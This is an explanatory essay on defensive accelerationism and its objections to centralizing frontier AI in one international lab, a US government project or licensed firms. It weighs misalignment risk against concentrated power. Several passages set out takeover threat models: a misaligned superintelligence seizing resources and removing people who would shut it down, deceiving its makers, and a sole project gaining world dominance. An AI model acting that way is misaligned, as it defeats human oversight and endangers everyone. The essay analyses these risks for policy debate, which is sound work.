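# Defensive accelerationist objections to centralizing frontier AI development for safety

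## What is defensive accelerationism, and why does it treat AI as an exception?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that societies should speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the term in November 2023, and it has since become one of the main positions in the argument over who may build advanced AI. Its supporters fear that such systems could escape human control, but unlike many who share that fear, they oppose confining frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) to one national project, one international laboratory or a few licensed firms. They argue that whoever held the monopoly could also become a danger, perhaps a permanent one.

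### Direction as well as speed

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto for markets and technological growth that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Buterin agreed with much of it. He reproduced a chart of life expectancy in which the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, each far smaller than the overall rise over the century. He concluded that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm.

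He disagreed about how the good results came about. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved after decades of worry about the climate had drawn engineers and money toward them. Profit-seeking alone would not have led to either. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk, he illustrated his view with a traveller who has a bear behind him and a fork in the road ahead, with a bright castle down one branch and a dark one down the other. The traveller will die if he stands still, and he may also die if he runs without looking where he is going.

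The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential". The last word comes from differential technology development, an older idea in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The idea is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that add to it. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a re-branding of their idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Restating the position in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) asked for technologies that distribute power as well as technologies that defend. A camera network that let a government catch every bomber would protect people but fail his test because only the government would control it.

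### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin's case for defensive technology includes a political argument that free government has a better chance where defence is easy. Switzerland devolves power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to the Alps. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped whole societies stay out of reach of the surrounding states. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a people either conquered or submitted. A community that is hard to invade has less need of a strong ruler to protect it, and defensive technology would give similar protection to communities without mountains.

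A few chosen cases cannot establish a law of history, and castles are an obvious counterexample. They were built for defence, but they also helped local lords dominate the people around them. Buterin addressed this in 2025, saying he wanted defence as in Switzerland or Zomia, and explicitly not as in medieval feudalism. The definition therefore has to include "decentralized" as a separate condition, because it matters who owns the defences.

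Another of Buterin's arguments comes from his experience with Ethereum and bears more directly on AI. The Gitcoin Grants programme let community members decide together which projects to fund. Buterin proposed letting them also take money away from projects they thought harmful, and a lot of people hated the idea. He came to think that decentralized groups are good at rewarding but bad at punishing, which is why even very democratic organizations tend to have a central board handle wrongdoing. Good defences reduce the amount of wrongdoing to handle. Secure software leaves less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and fast vaccines leave less reason for compulsion in a pandemic.

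His list of useful defences covers four areas:

- **Physical resilience:** local power, food production and satellite internet, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.
- **Biology:** air filtering, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that people can make locally and give to themselves.
- **Computer security:** hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are.
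- **Information:** tools such as Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favours notes that users from opposing political camps both approve.

Buterin admits that this sorting is imprecise in borderline cases. He is also wary of weapons, including those built for defence. He told 80,000 Hours that an engineer may join the field because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that something completely different is happening in Gaza.

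### The contrast with e/acc

The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological progress in general, including AI. The best-known advocate of e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and runs the hardware company Extropic. Buterin calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. Like e/acc supporters, he thinks American drug regulators are far too slow and that delays to covid tests and vaccines did great harm.

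Buterin disagrees with e/acc about whether anyone should steer technological progress. He also objects to its enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only for someone willing to bet that the dominant power, today the United States, will stay both dominant and good. Buterin and Verdon debated the matter in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The episode notes, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, contrast pushing progress as fast as possible with accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

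Both opponents and developers of technology can abuse d/acc's selectivity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suggested that opponents could use d/acc to block any project by arguing that some other project would be more defensive. Buterin thought this was fair and added that developers can describe whatever they were already building as the defensive version. He had seen people in Ethereum do this with his blog posts. His 2023 essay doesn't prevent this, since it offers examples and a direction but no procedure for settling disputed cases.

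### Who else holds the view

Many people besides Buterin have adopted d/acc, though often only in part. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Entrepreneur First, the startup incubator he co-founded, then opened a programme for it, which 80,000 Hours advertised alongside the interview. Founders receive a stipend for twelve weeks, and the incubator gets an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay as a thoughtful account of what it would mean to take differential technology development seriously. He also noted that safety is a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not specified what market changes would fix this.

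Safety groups were friendly as well. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, a newsletter for general readers, presented d/acc as a path between unrestrained development and absolute government control. In November 2024, Devcon, the Ethereum community's conference, hosted a one-day summit on d/acc, where the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). These supporters do not form a movement with an agreed programme. Someone who funds air filters and better software security need not have any opinion about an international AI laboratory, and fewer people object to centralization than support defensive technology.

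### Why AI is different: systems that nobody controls

Buterin trusts the historical record for most inventions but doubts that it applies to AI. People feared the printing press, the telephone and contraception, and on balance the pessimists were wrong each time. AI, however, may be a new kind of mind, in which case the better comparisons are much rarer events, such as humans overtaking the other apes. Developers are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and beyond it toward superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

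A superintelligence could be dangerous without being malicious. More resources would help it reach almost any goal, and people are using many of the Earth's resources. It would also fail if somebody shut it down, and people are the ones likely to try. Gaining resources and removing threats would therefore help with nearly every goal, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence. Designers could try to give the system the goal of caring for people, but nobody knows how to do this in a way that would hold up in situations they never expected. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, and a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction.

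The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody knows how to reliably instil a goal in an AI. If engineers could do this, the rest of the argument would lose its force. Buterin calls the story speculative and says that people should be wary of complex multi-step stories, though he adds that this one has survived over a decade of scrutiny. In a 2022 survey he cites, machine-learning researchers gave on average a 5 to 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but this figure measures opinion in a field with no past cases to count. His own estimate was around 10% in 2023, and he told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had lowered it to 8 or 9%, chiefly because progress had looked slower over the previous year. That reason now looks weaker, as Buterin (2026) remarks in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

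Even a well-meaning superintelligence would trouble Buterin. When he asked for an appealing future with superintelligent AI, the most popular answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run everything and people are in effect their pets. He compares humans staying in charge of a superintelligence to an eight-year-old legally owning an adult slave, who would surely talk the child into signing a release before long. Nielsen finds this plausible but too quick, because chess computers are vastly better than any human player and humans still run the world championship. The example shows that superior skill does not automatically bring control, but it is less reassuring about systems that, unlike chess programs, are also skilled at persuasion and planning.

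### Why AI is different: rulers who need nobody

Buterin's other reason for caution is that AI could make despotism easier. He cites the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away." The despot of a large empire could not watch everyone and had to work through local officials, who diluted his orders, so his opponents could always find somewhere to hide and regroup. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI may now let a ruler watch everyone. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers in 2023 with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control an entire country.

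Some of this has already happened. Buterin described to 80,000 Hours how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterwards with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. This means the state no longer needs large numbers of police at the protest itself.

A government still needs soldiers to fight a war, and soldiers can refuse. Buterin credits people inside the institutions of power with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall and saving lives during the Holocaust. A ruler with a robot army would face no such check and could start a war within hours of losing his temper. Nielsen wrote that he had largely missed this point before. Even dictators have needed some consent to fight a war over months or years, but with robot armies they may not. The result could be lock-in, a political or technical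 arrangement that nobody can undo.

Nielsen also raises a puzzle that counts against the gloomiest reading. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they have not behaved like the Stasi. He finds the usual explanations, that companies have no prisons and that customers can leave, only partly convincing. The means of total surveillance therefore do not always produce tyranny. The argument about lock-in doesn't require that they always do, because if an arrangement cannot be undone, one bad holder is enough to produce tyranny, however well earlier holders behaved.

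### Where the two fears collide

The risk of misalignment is a reason to have few AI developers. Buterin, describing the case for centralization to Wiblin, said that a single controlling body could press a kill switch when the time came, and that rivals would not goad each other into taking risks. But the same body would hold the most powerful instrument of control ever made, and he called the result a Big Brother "from which there is no escape." The risk of unchecked rulers is therefore a reason to have many developers.

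The conflict is sharpest over enforcement. Buterin expects that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own graphics chips. Enforcing a ban that strict would require the kind of surveillance he fears giving a ruler. But he doesn't want to leave the industry alone either. He told 80,000 Hours that continuing as now and nationalizing AI both tend to end in totalitarian control. He also accepts some government action. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists international oversight and open access to models among the checks he now favours.

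Wiblin suspected that this conflict explains much of the public quarrel about AI risk. On his account, people who appear to be arguing about whether machines will deceive their makers are really disagreeing about how far to trust authority. He traced his own trust to a childhood in well-governed Australia; Buterin answered that he was "from Mother Russia." In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post about the interview, a reader worried about AGI admitted to having missed how strongly fear of centralized power drives opposition to AI regulation. If Wiblin is right, better evidence about misalignment will not settle the dispute by itself, because people who agree on the odds of a rogue AI can still disagree about whom to trust to prevent one.

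Wiblin said he could not think of a safety policy that would satisfy people who trust no authority, and Buterin called the problem challenging. Buterin's main suggestion was to push defensive technology perhaps fifty times harder, but he conceded that this might come too late if superintelligence was five years away rather than fifty. He has since proposed legal liability and a temporary cut in the world's AI computing power in case timelines are that short. Supporters of centralized development start from the same short timelines and think only a single controlled builder can act fast enough.

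## Which proposals would centralize frontier AI, and how are they meant to make it safer?

Supporters of centralization disagree about who the sole developer should be. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one laboratory for the whole world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), why he expected the American government to take charge of the leading companies' work. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, asked lawmakers for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Other proposals would leave development to private firms but require them to hold a licence.

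| Proposal | Who builds | Who decides | What others may not do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | Member states, under a treaty | Train any model above a set amount of computing power | Cloud providers refuse large training runs; members control chip exports |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | The leading Western labs, merged | The US government, with Congress paying | Foreign governments give up their own superintelligence projects | Shared benefits for countries that comply; a US-led nonproliferation regime for the rest |
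| The Commission's programme | Companies under government contract | Congress and the executive branch | Nothing stated | None stated |
| Licensing | Approved private firms | A regulator | Train or release frontier models without permission | Inspections and penalties |

### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis think that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They conclude that someone must monitor development as it happens and be able to stop it, and that this requires a single facility with a monopoly and a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. They suggest limiting those other runs to 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). One version of the proposal adds a lower threshold, above which developers would have to report to their national authorities and submit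 to audits.

Enforcement would begin with the cloud companies. Nearly all AI developers work with them, and they already track the size of the jobs they run, so member governments would order them to refuse any run above the limit. As chips get cheaper and more powerful, more groups will be able to assemble enough of them to exceed the limit. So members would also track AI chips through the supply chain, and deny chips, designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

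Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would build something more capable only after proving the current system safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Staff would accept background checks, lifestyle monitoring and non-compete clauses, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as systems for finding cures, and the members would share the results. Companies elsewhere could keep building specialized AI for uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection.

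The plan covers chips in much more detail than politics. It contains no voting rules, and Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside the question of whether governments would agree to it. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, leaves it to "world leaders and AI experts" to decide when an innovation is safe enough to go ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one site. Wide membership strengthens the moratorium but makes secrets harder to keep. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit on computing power if better algorithms let developers build the most dangerous models without exceeding it.

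### An American project

Aschenbrenner presents his Project mainly as a prediction. He expects officials to conclude, around 2026 or 2027, that AI will decide the military balance, and to start a government project by 2028 at the latest. This would not require outright nationalization, since the leading labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power.

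But he also argues that this is the only sane option, because a chief executive in sole command of a superintelligence could overthrow the government. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, since officials would have to make life-or-death decisions on unclear evidence every week. He suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials, because during the Manhattan Project even the vice president didn't know what was going on. He adds that the state has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and that these have lasted for centuries, whereas the labs' governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. However, generals' refusal may no longer be a safeguard if rulers get the robot armies that Buterin fears.

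Abroad, Aschenbrenner wants a close alliance of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, that pools its resources. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would go back to selling civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He admits he is not confident the government would do the job competently.

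The Commission's request is shorter and has a different purpose. The Commission wants Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report, which lists this request first among its ten key recommendations. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others. The recommendation does not require companies to merge or forbid anyone to compete. It would centralize funding and priority for supplies, and whether it led to a monopoly would depend on how officials spent the money.

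### Licensing

Licensing centralizes AI development less than a single project does, because the approved firms remain separate and can still race each other, but it gives one regulator the power to hold them all back at once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines licensing with a prohibition. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, wrote that under the draft, labs would then need the agency's permission to work on "advanced" AI and would have to open their data centres and computer systems to it. The agency could change the threshold for what counts as advanced. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20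 years.

Above that line, the bill goes further than licensing and bans anyone from building a superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across a wide range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. Sanders and Casar want no one to build such systems, whereas Aschenbrenner and the Commission want a government project to build them first.

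### The safety case

One argument for a single project is that competition gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, even if they would all rather be careful. A developer with close rivals loses ground whenever it spends months on testing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how centralization could help and how it could do harm. Forethought, the research group that published it, suspects the harm would be greater. If the Western companies became one project, it would have no Western competitor, and pooling their chips might also put it further ahead of everyone else.

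Such a lead would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the systems first become capable of causing a catastrophe and safety work matters most. Aschenbrenner imagines officials at that stage wondering whether ambiguous measurements justify delaying the next training run by three months. A company whose competitor is two months behind would lose its lead by waiting, but a project more than a year ahead would have time to find out what was wrong.

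A single project is also meant to protect the lead from theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can run the model without doing the research or taking the same precautions. A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to probe, and the intelligence services could help protect it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If that is even partly true, a lab that pauses out of caution only gives time to whoever stole its work. The same document cautions that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

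A single project would also make fewer attempts to build superintelligence than several independent ones, with the best safety researchers and all the inspectors in one place. If one misaligned superintelligence could do irreparable harm and no other system could stop it, every independent attempt would add another chance of disaster. This argument is strong if attack is much easier than defence, and weaker if other AI systems and well-prepared societies can contain a failure. D/acc supporters hope to make such containment possible.

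### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made a more general argument for strong control. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball only by luck.

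Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Closing every physics department would not have kept the method secret, because graduate students would have worked it out. Banning glass would also have failed, because pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant police surveillance.

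Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group within their borders from breaking the law, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

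Bostrom thinks slowing dangerous research and screening the people who do it would help in some cases, but that protection against black balls in general would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he describes a society where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He says governments may have to build at least the capacity for such control in advance, because a dangerous discovery could give them only hours or days of warning.

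Superintelligence may or may not be a black ball, and how much control it would require depends on how hard it is to build. As long as frontier training takes vast numbers of scarce chips, superintelligence resembles the real atomic bomb, and MAGIC might only need to supervise a few cloud and chip companies. If small groups could one day train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, it would resemble the hypothetical bomb made of glass and batteries. MAGIC would then lower the computing limit, as planned, and bring more and more people's machines under supervision.

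Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also leaves open whether the benefits of such control outweigh the dangers, and the dangers he names are much like those Buterin describes. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology or special interest might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way.

Bostrom formulated differential technological development, the older idea behind d/acc. He thinks it can gain time but cannot by itself solve a lasting problem in which protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. The dispute over centralization is therefore partly about whether superintelligence poses such a problem.

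### Safety or a race with China

The safety argument for centralization assumes that whoever leads will give up some of that lead to be cautious. MAGIC's founders would write this caution into its mandate and try to remove the largest rival by agreement, by bringing China in as a member. The Commission's programme would exist to win a race, and the commissioners' recommendation did not mention misalignment or any test that a system must pass before work on the next one begins. The argument that a monopoly could pause without losing its lead therefore does not automatically apply to a programme that Congress would fund to move quickly.

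Forethought describes several ways in which a race could undo the advantages of a merger. China might merge its own projects in response, leaving the American lead the same or smaller. It might also try harder to steal the weights, since they would be worth more, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it harder to stop at the critical moment, even with a larger lead. But a big enough lead could make racing less urgent, so Forethought considers the overall effect on the US-China race unclear. Aschenbrenner relies on this more hopeful outcome. He wants the Project to win and to use part of its lead for safety, which works only if the lead is real and officials are willing to use it.

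The history of the Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that these proposals would work as intended. Many of its scientists justified joining by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Bostrom recounts that they kept working after Germany's defeat. Secrecy also worked less well than Hausenloy and colleagues suggest when they cite the project's success in hiding its purpose despite employing about 130,000 people. The project kept its secret better from Congress than from the Soviet Union, which had help from spies inside the project and tested its own bomb four years after the war. Bostrom adds that the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without the spies. One case from the 1940s can't show how an AI project would go, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

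Competition with China does not always lead to calls for centralization, either. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The report found that they were widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight alternative could compete on price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is about building one, which would add to the spread of capable models that MAGIC would stop.

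### Where governments and advocates stand in late 2026

The United States still has several competing frontier developers, and federal oversight of them is mostly voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national-security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear whether the framework would be truly voluntary. The federal government has already gone further on exports. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, the first direct use of American export controls on model weights.

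Pressure for more control grew in September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pledge to do so and paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. These steps resemble the coordinated pause that supporters of centralization want, but competing companies took them by agreement and could abandon them. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

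Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have so far taken a lighter approach, passing frontier-AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

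Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. After the Democrats won the November elections, Wilkins wrote that the bill was gaining support but that moderate Democrats had not yet committed themselves.

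Proposals for an international project have advanced less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a design called "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led consortium modeled on the organization behind the first global satellite network. But Forethought published most of the series as unfinished work and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

Calls for national control now come from the left as well as from people worried about China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control AI, which he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control. Like d/acc, Ackerman fears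 a few people holding too much power, but he would transfer that power to the state.

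## Why does d/acc distrust any single builder of superintelligence?

Transferring the oligarchs' power to the state, as Ackerman wants, would not satisfy Buterin, who objects to the amount of power as well as to the people holding it. In 2023 Buterin complained of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. He makes his case against such plans in pieces, across several essays and an interview. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

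1. Whoever alone built a superintelligence would become, in effect, a world government.
2. People do not trust any existing institution with that much power.
3. AI could make such a government permanent.
4. A monopoly meant to prevent one disaster therefore risks another of comparable size.

The premise about trust describes public opinion, and an institution that nobody trusts might still govern well. Buterin therefore also needs to show that the distrust is deserved, which he tries to do with examples of central bodies that failed.

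### From laboratory to world government

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin warned that MAGIC, the proposed international laboratory, would have a natural path to becoming a "de-facto minimal world government" if it created superintelligence. He did not describe the path, but Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* (2026) lays it out step by step, while reaching very different conclusions about what to do.

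Even if engineers can make an AGI follow instructions, they must still decide whose instructions count when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the project built. If AI systems then took over AI research and improved themselves quickly enough (an intelligence explosion), the project would soon have superintelligence. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Forethought imagines such a project automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very rapidly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and sabotaging anyone who tried to catch up. The project alone would decide whether to give its power away, for instance by publishing its models.

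This would require AI progress to be so fast that rivals had little time to react, and to continue until the project's systems were far better than everyone else's. The project would also have to manage without much help from outsiders. If it needed foreign parts to make chips, for example, the countries that made them could demand access to the model in return. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but it does not know how fast, sustained or concentrated one would be, and says only that the evidence cannot rule out an extreme case. In a milder case, the sole builder might become enormously rich without being able to govern anyone.

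A private company is the builder least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can watch it and can take it over. A government project has no government above it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold supplies. A coalition of countries would be harder to check from outside, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. MAGIC's ban on large training runs elsewhere is meant as a safety measure, but it would also remove any rival able to resist MAGIC's own laboratory.

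Supporters of centralization can reply that the same concerns apply to whoever builds AGI first, including the winner of an open competition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin told Buterin that the first vastly superhuman AI will probably belong to a large company or a government, and that neither is likely to give it to everybody. If progress is as explosive as the argument assumes, refusing to plan a monopoly may leave it to chance who gets one. Forethought adds that a government would probably seize a private project once it saw what was happening, which would produce a national project anyway, but a hasty one with no foreign partners. To answer this, d/acc supporters need a reason to think that rivals could keep up with the leader, and Buterin is unsure that they could.

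The world-government argument also assumes that engineers have solved alignment, since otherwise the AI would be in charge instead of the board. The danger from an all-powerful builder therefore grows as the risk of a rogue machine falls, so better alignment research makes the builder's character matter more.

### Buterin's polls, and what they can show

In November 2023, Buterin asked his followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous to release to everyone, they would rather let one body monopolize it or delay it by ten years. He polled them on three platforms about each of three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. According to the results that Nielsen reproduces, a majority chose delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them.

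Early in his essay, Buterin was surprised by this result and worried that people had forgotten how much would be lost in a ten-year delay. Later he cited it as evidence that people do not trust any specific governance mechanism to build a superintelligence, and said that anyone pursuing AI regulation should understand this distrust.

Nielsen sympathized with the voters but pointed to a big selection effect. Buterin's followers tend to be people who want an alternative to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose central control. More votes from the same followers would have reduced random error but not this bias. The nine results are also not independent, since the same people could have voted on several versions. The polls are still evidence that this group's objection went beyond a dislike of governments, because its members also rejected a corporation as the monopolist.

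The poll's wording also limits what the result shows. Voters could choose only between a monopoly and a ten-year delay for everyone, and many supporters of centralization doubt that anyone can arrange such a delay. Someone who prefers the delay might still choose a national project over an uncontrolled race.

Forethought cites a much broader survey, though it did not ask about AI. Among citizens of 24 countries, 64% said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, 31% agreed. The survey does not directly contradict Buterin's polls, because people who want a strong leader at home may not accept a foreign one ruling the whole world. But it gives good reason to doubt that most people share his followers' dislike of concentrated power.

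Buterin makes a better argument that does not depend on polls. He told 80,000 Hours that distrust of authority can look like a weird libertarian concern but is "a prime motivator for half of geopolitics." Many countries ban centralized American technology, partly because their governments want local products they can use for spying and partly because they fear American spying. He said a lot of people might accept their own government as world dictator, so he suggested imagining a lottery that could give the role to the American, Russian or Chinese government. Even if the American government won, it would be uncertain who would lead it. When he spoke in 2024, prediction markets gave Donald Trump about a 52% chance of winning the presidency and Joe Biden about 35%, and few Americans would have trusted both men equally with such power.

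### Could anyone design a body worth trusting?

Forethought responds by proposing a better institution. It would prefer a government project to a private one because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. It wants several democracies to share control, so that if one became more authoritarian the others could oppose it. Countries left outside should receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

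The voting rules also need care. If each person had a vote, a country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought therefore suggests votes with fixed weights, though it admits that these could eventually become very disproportionate. It says these features are more desirable if a project might become a world government, but does not claim they are best all things considered.

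The proposal to limit control to democracies rests partly on the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the world's eight billion adds only about one more. Forethought infers that a coalition of democracies would capture most of the gain in moral diversity. This may be right about the range of values a project would represent, but it does little for people in the excluded countries, who would have no vote under either a single ruler or the coalition. Buterin uses his imaginary draw to ask everyone to consider the position of these people.

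Wiblin asked whether somebody could create a new authority that people would hate less than existing governments. Buterin had no design to offer, but he thinks people want clear limits on a safety body, so they can be sure nobody will use it to enforce one faction's side of a culture war. The United Nations won wide acceptance partly because its founders kept it weak. Nuclear controls are quite intrusive, but he thinks they worked well because they apply only to nuclear weapons. He could not name an equally clear limit for AGI. A narrow mandate would also be harder to enforce on a laboratory that alone possessed superintelligence, because the laboratory's power would not depend on its charter.

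### When the centre is the source of the danger

In his 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that "the center is often itself the source of risk." A central authority can stop reckless competitors and small groups, but it may have nobody to stop its own mistakes. Some of his examples support this much better than others.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure for profit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* in the *Harvard Law Review*. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of "consistent candor." Ten days later, Buterin wrote that the episode made the structure look like an "abject failure." A few unelected people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to quit en masse. He noted that the employees had formed something like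 a trade union to side with a billionaire.

Altman soon had his job back, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that the nonprofit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism." Buterin thought the board had too much unaccountable power, but on this account it had too little. The second account fits the outcome better, since the board lost. The case is good evidence that a small board may fail to restrain a rich company, but weaker evidence that a central authority will misuse the power it has. The employees won because OpenAI could not do without them, and a company whose AI could do their work would have had less to fear from a walkout.

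Buterin's other examples come from the Covid pandemic:

- **Virus research:** Several major governments funded gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or more harmful. Buterin writes that this research "may have been" the source of the pandemic. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so the example works only if one disputed theory is true.
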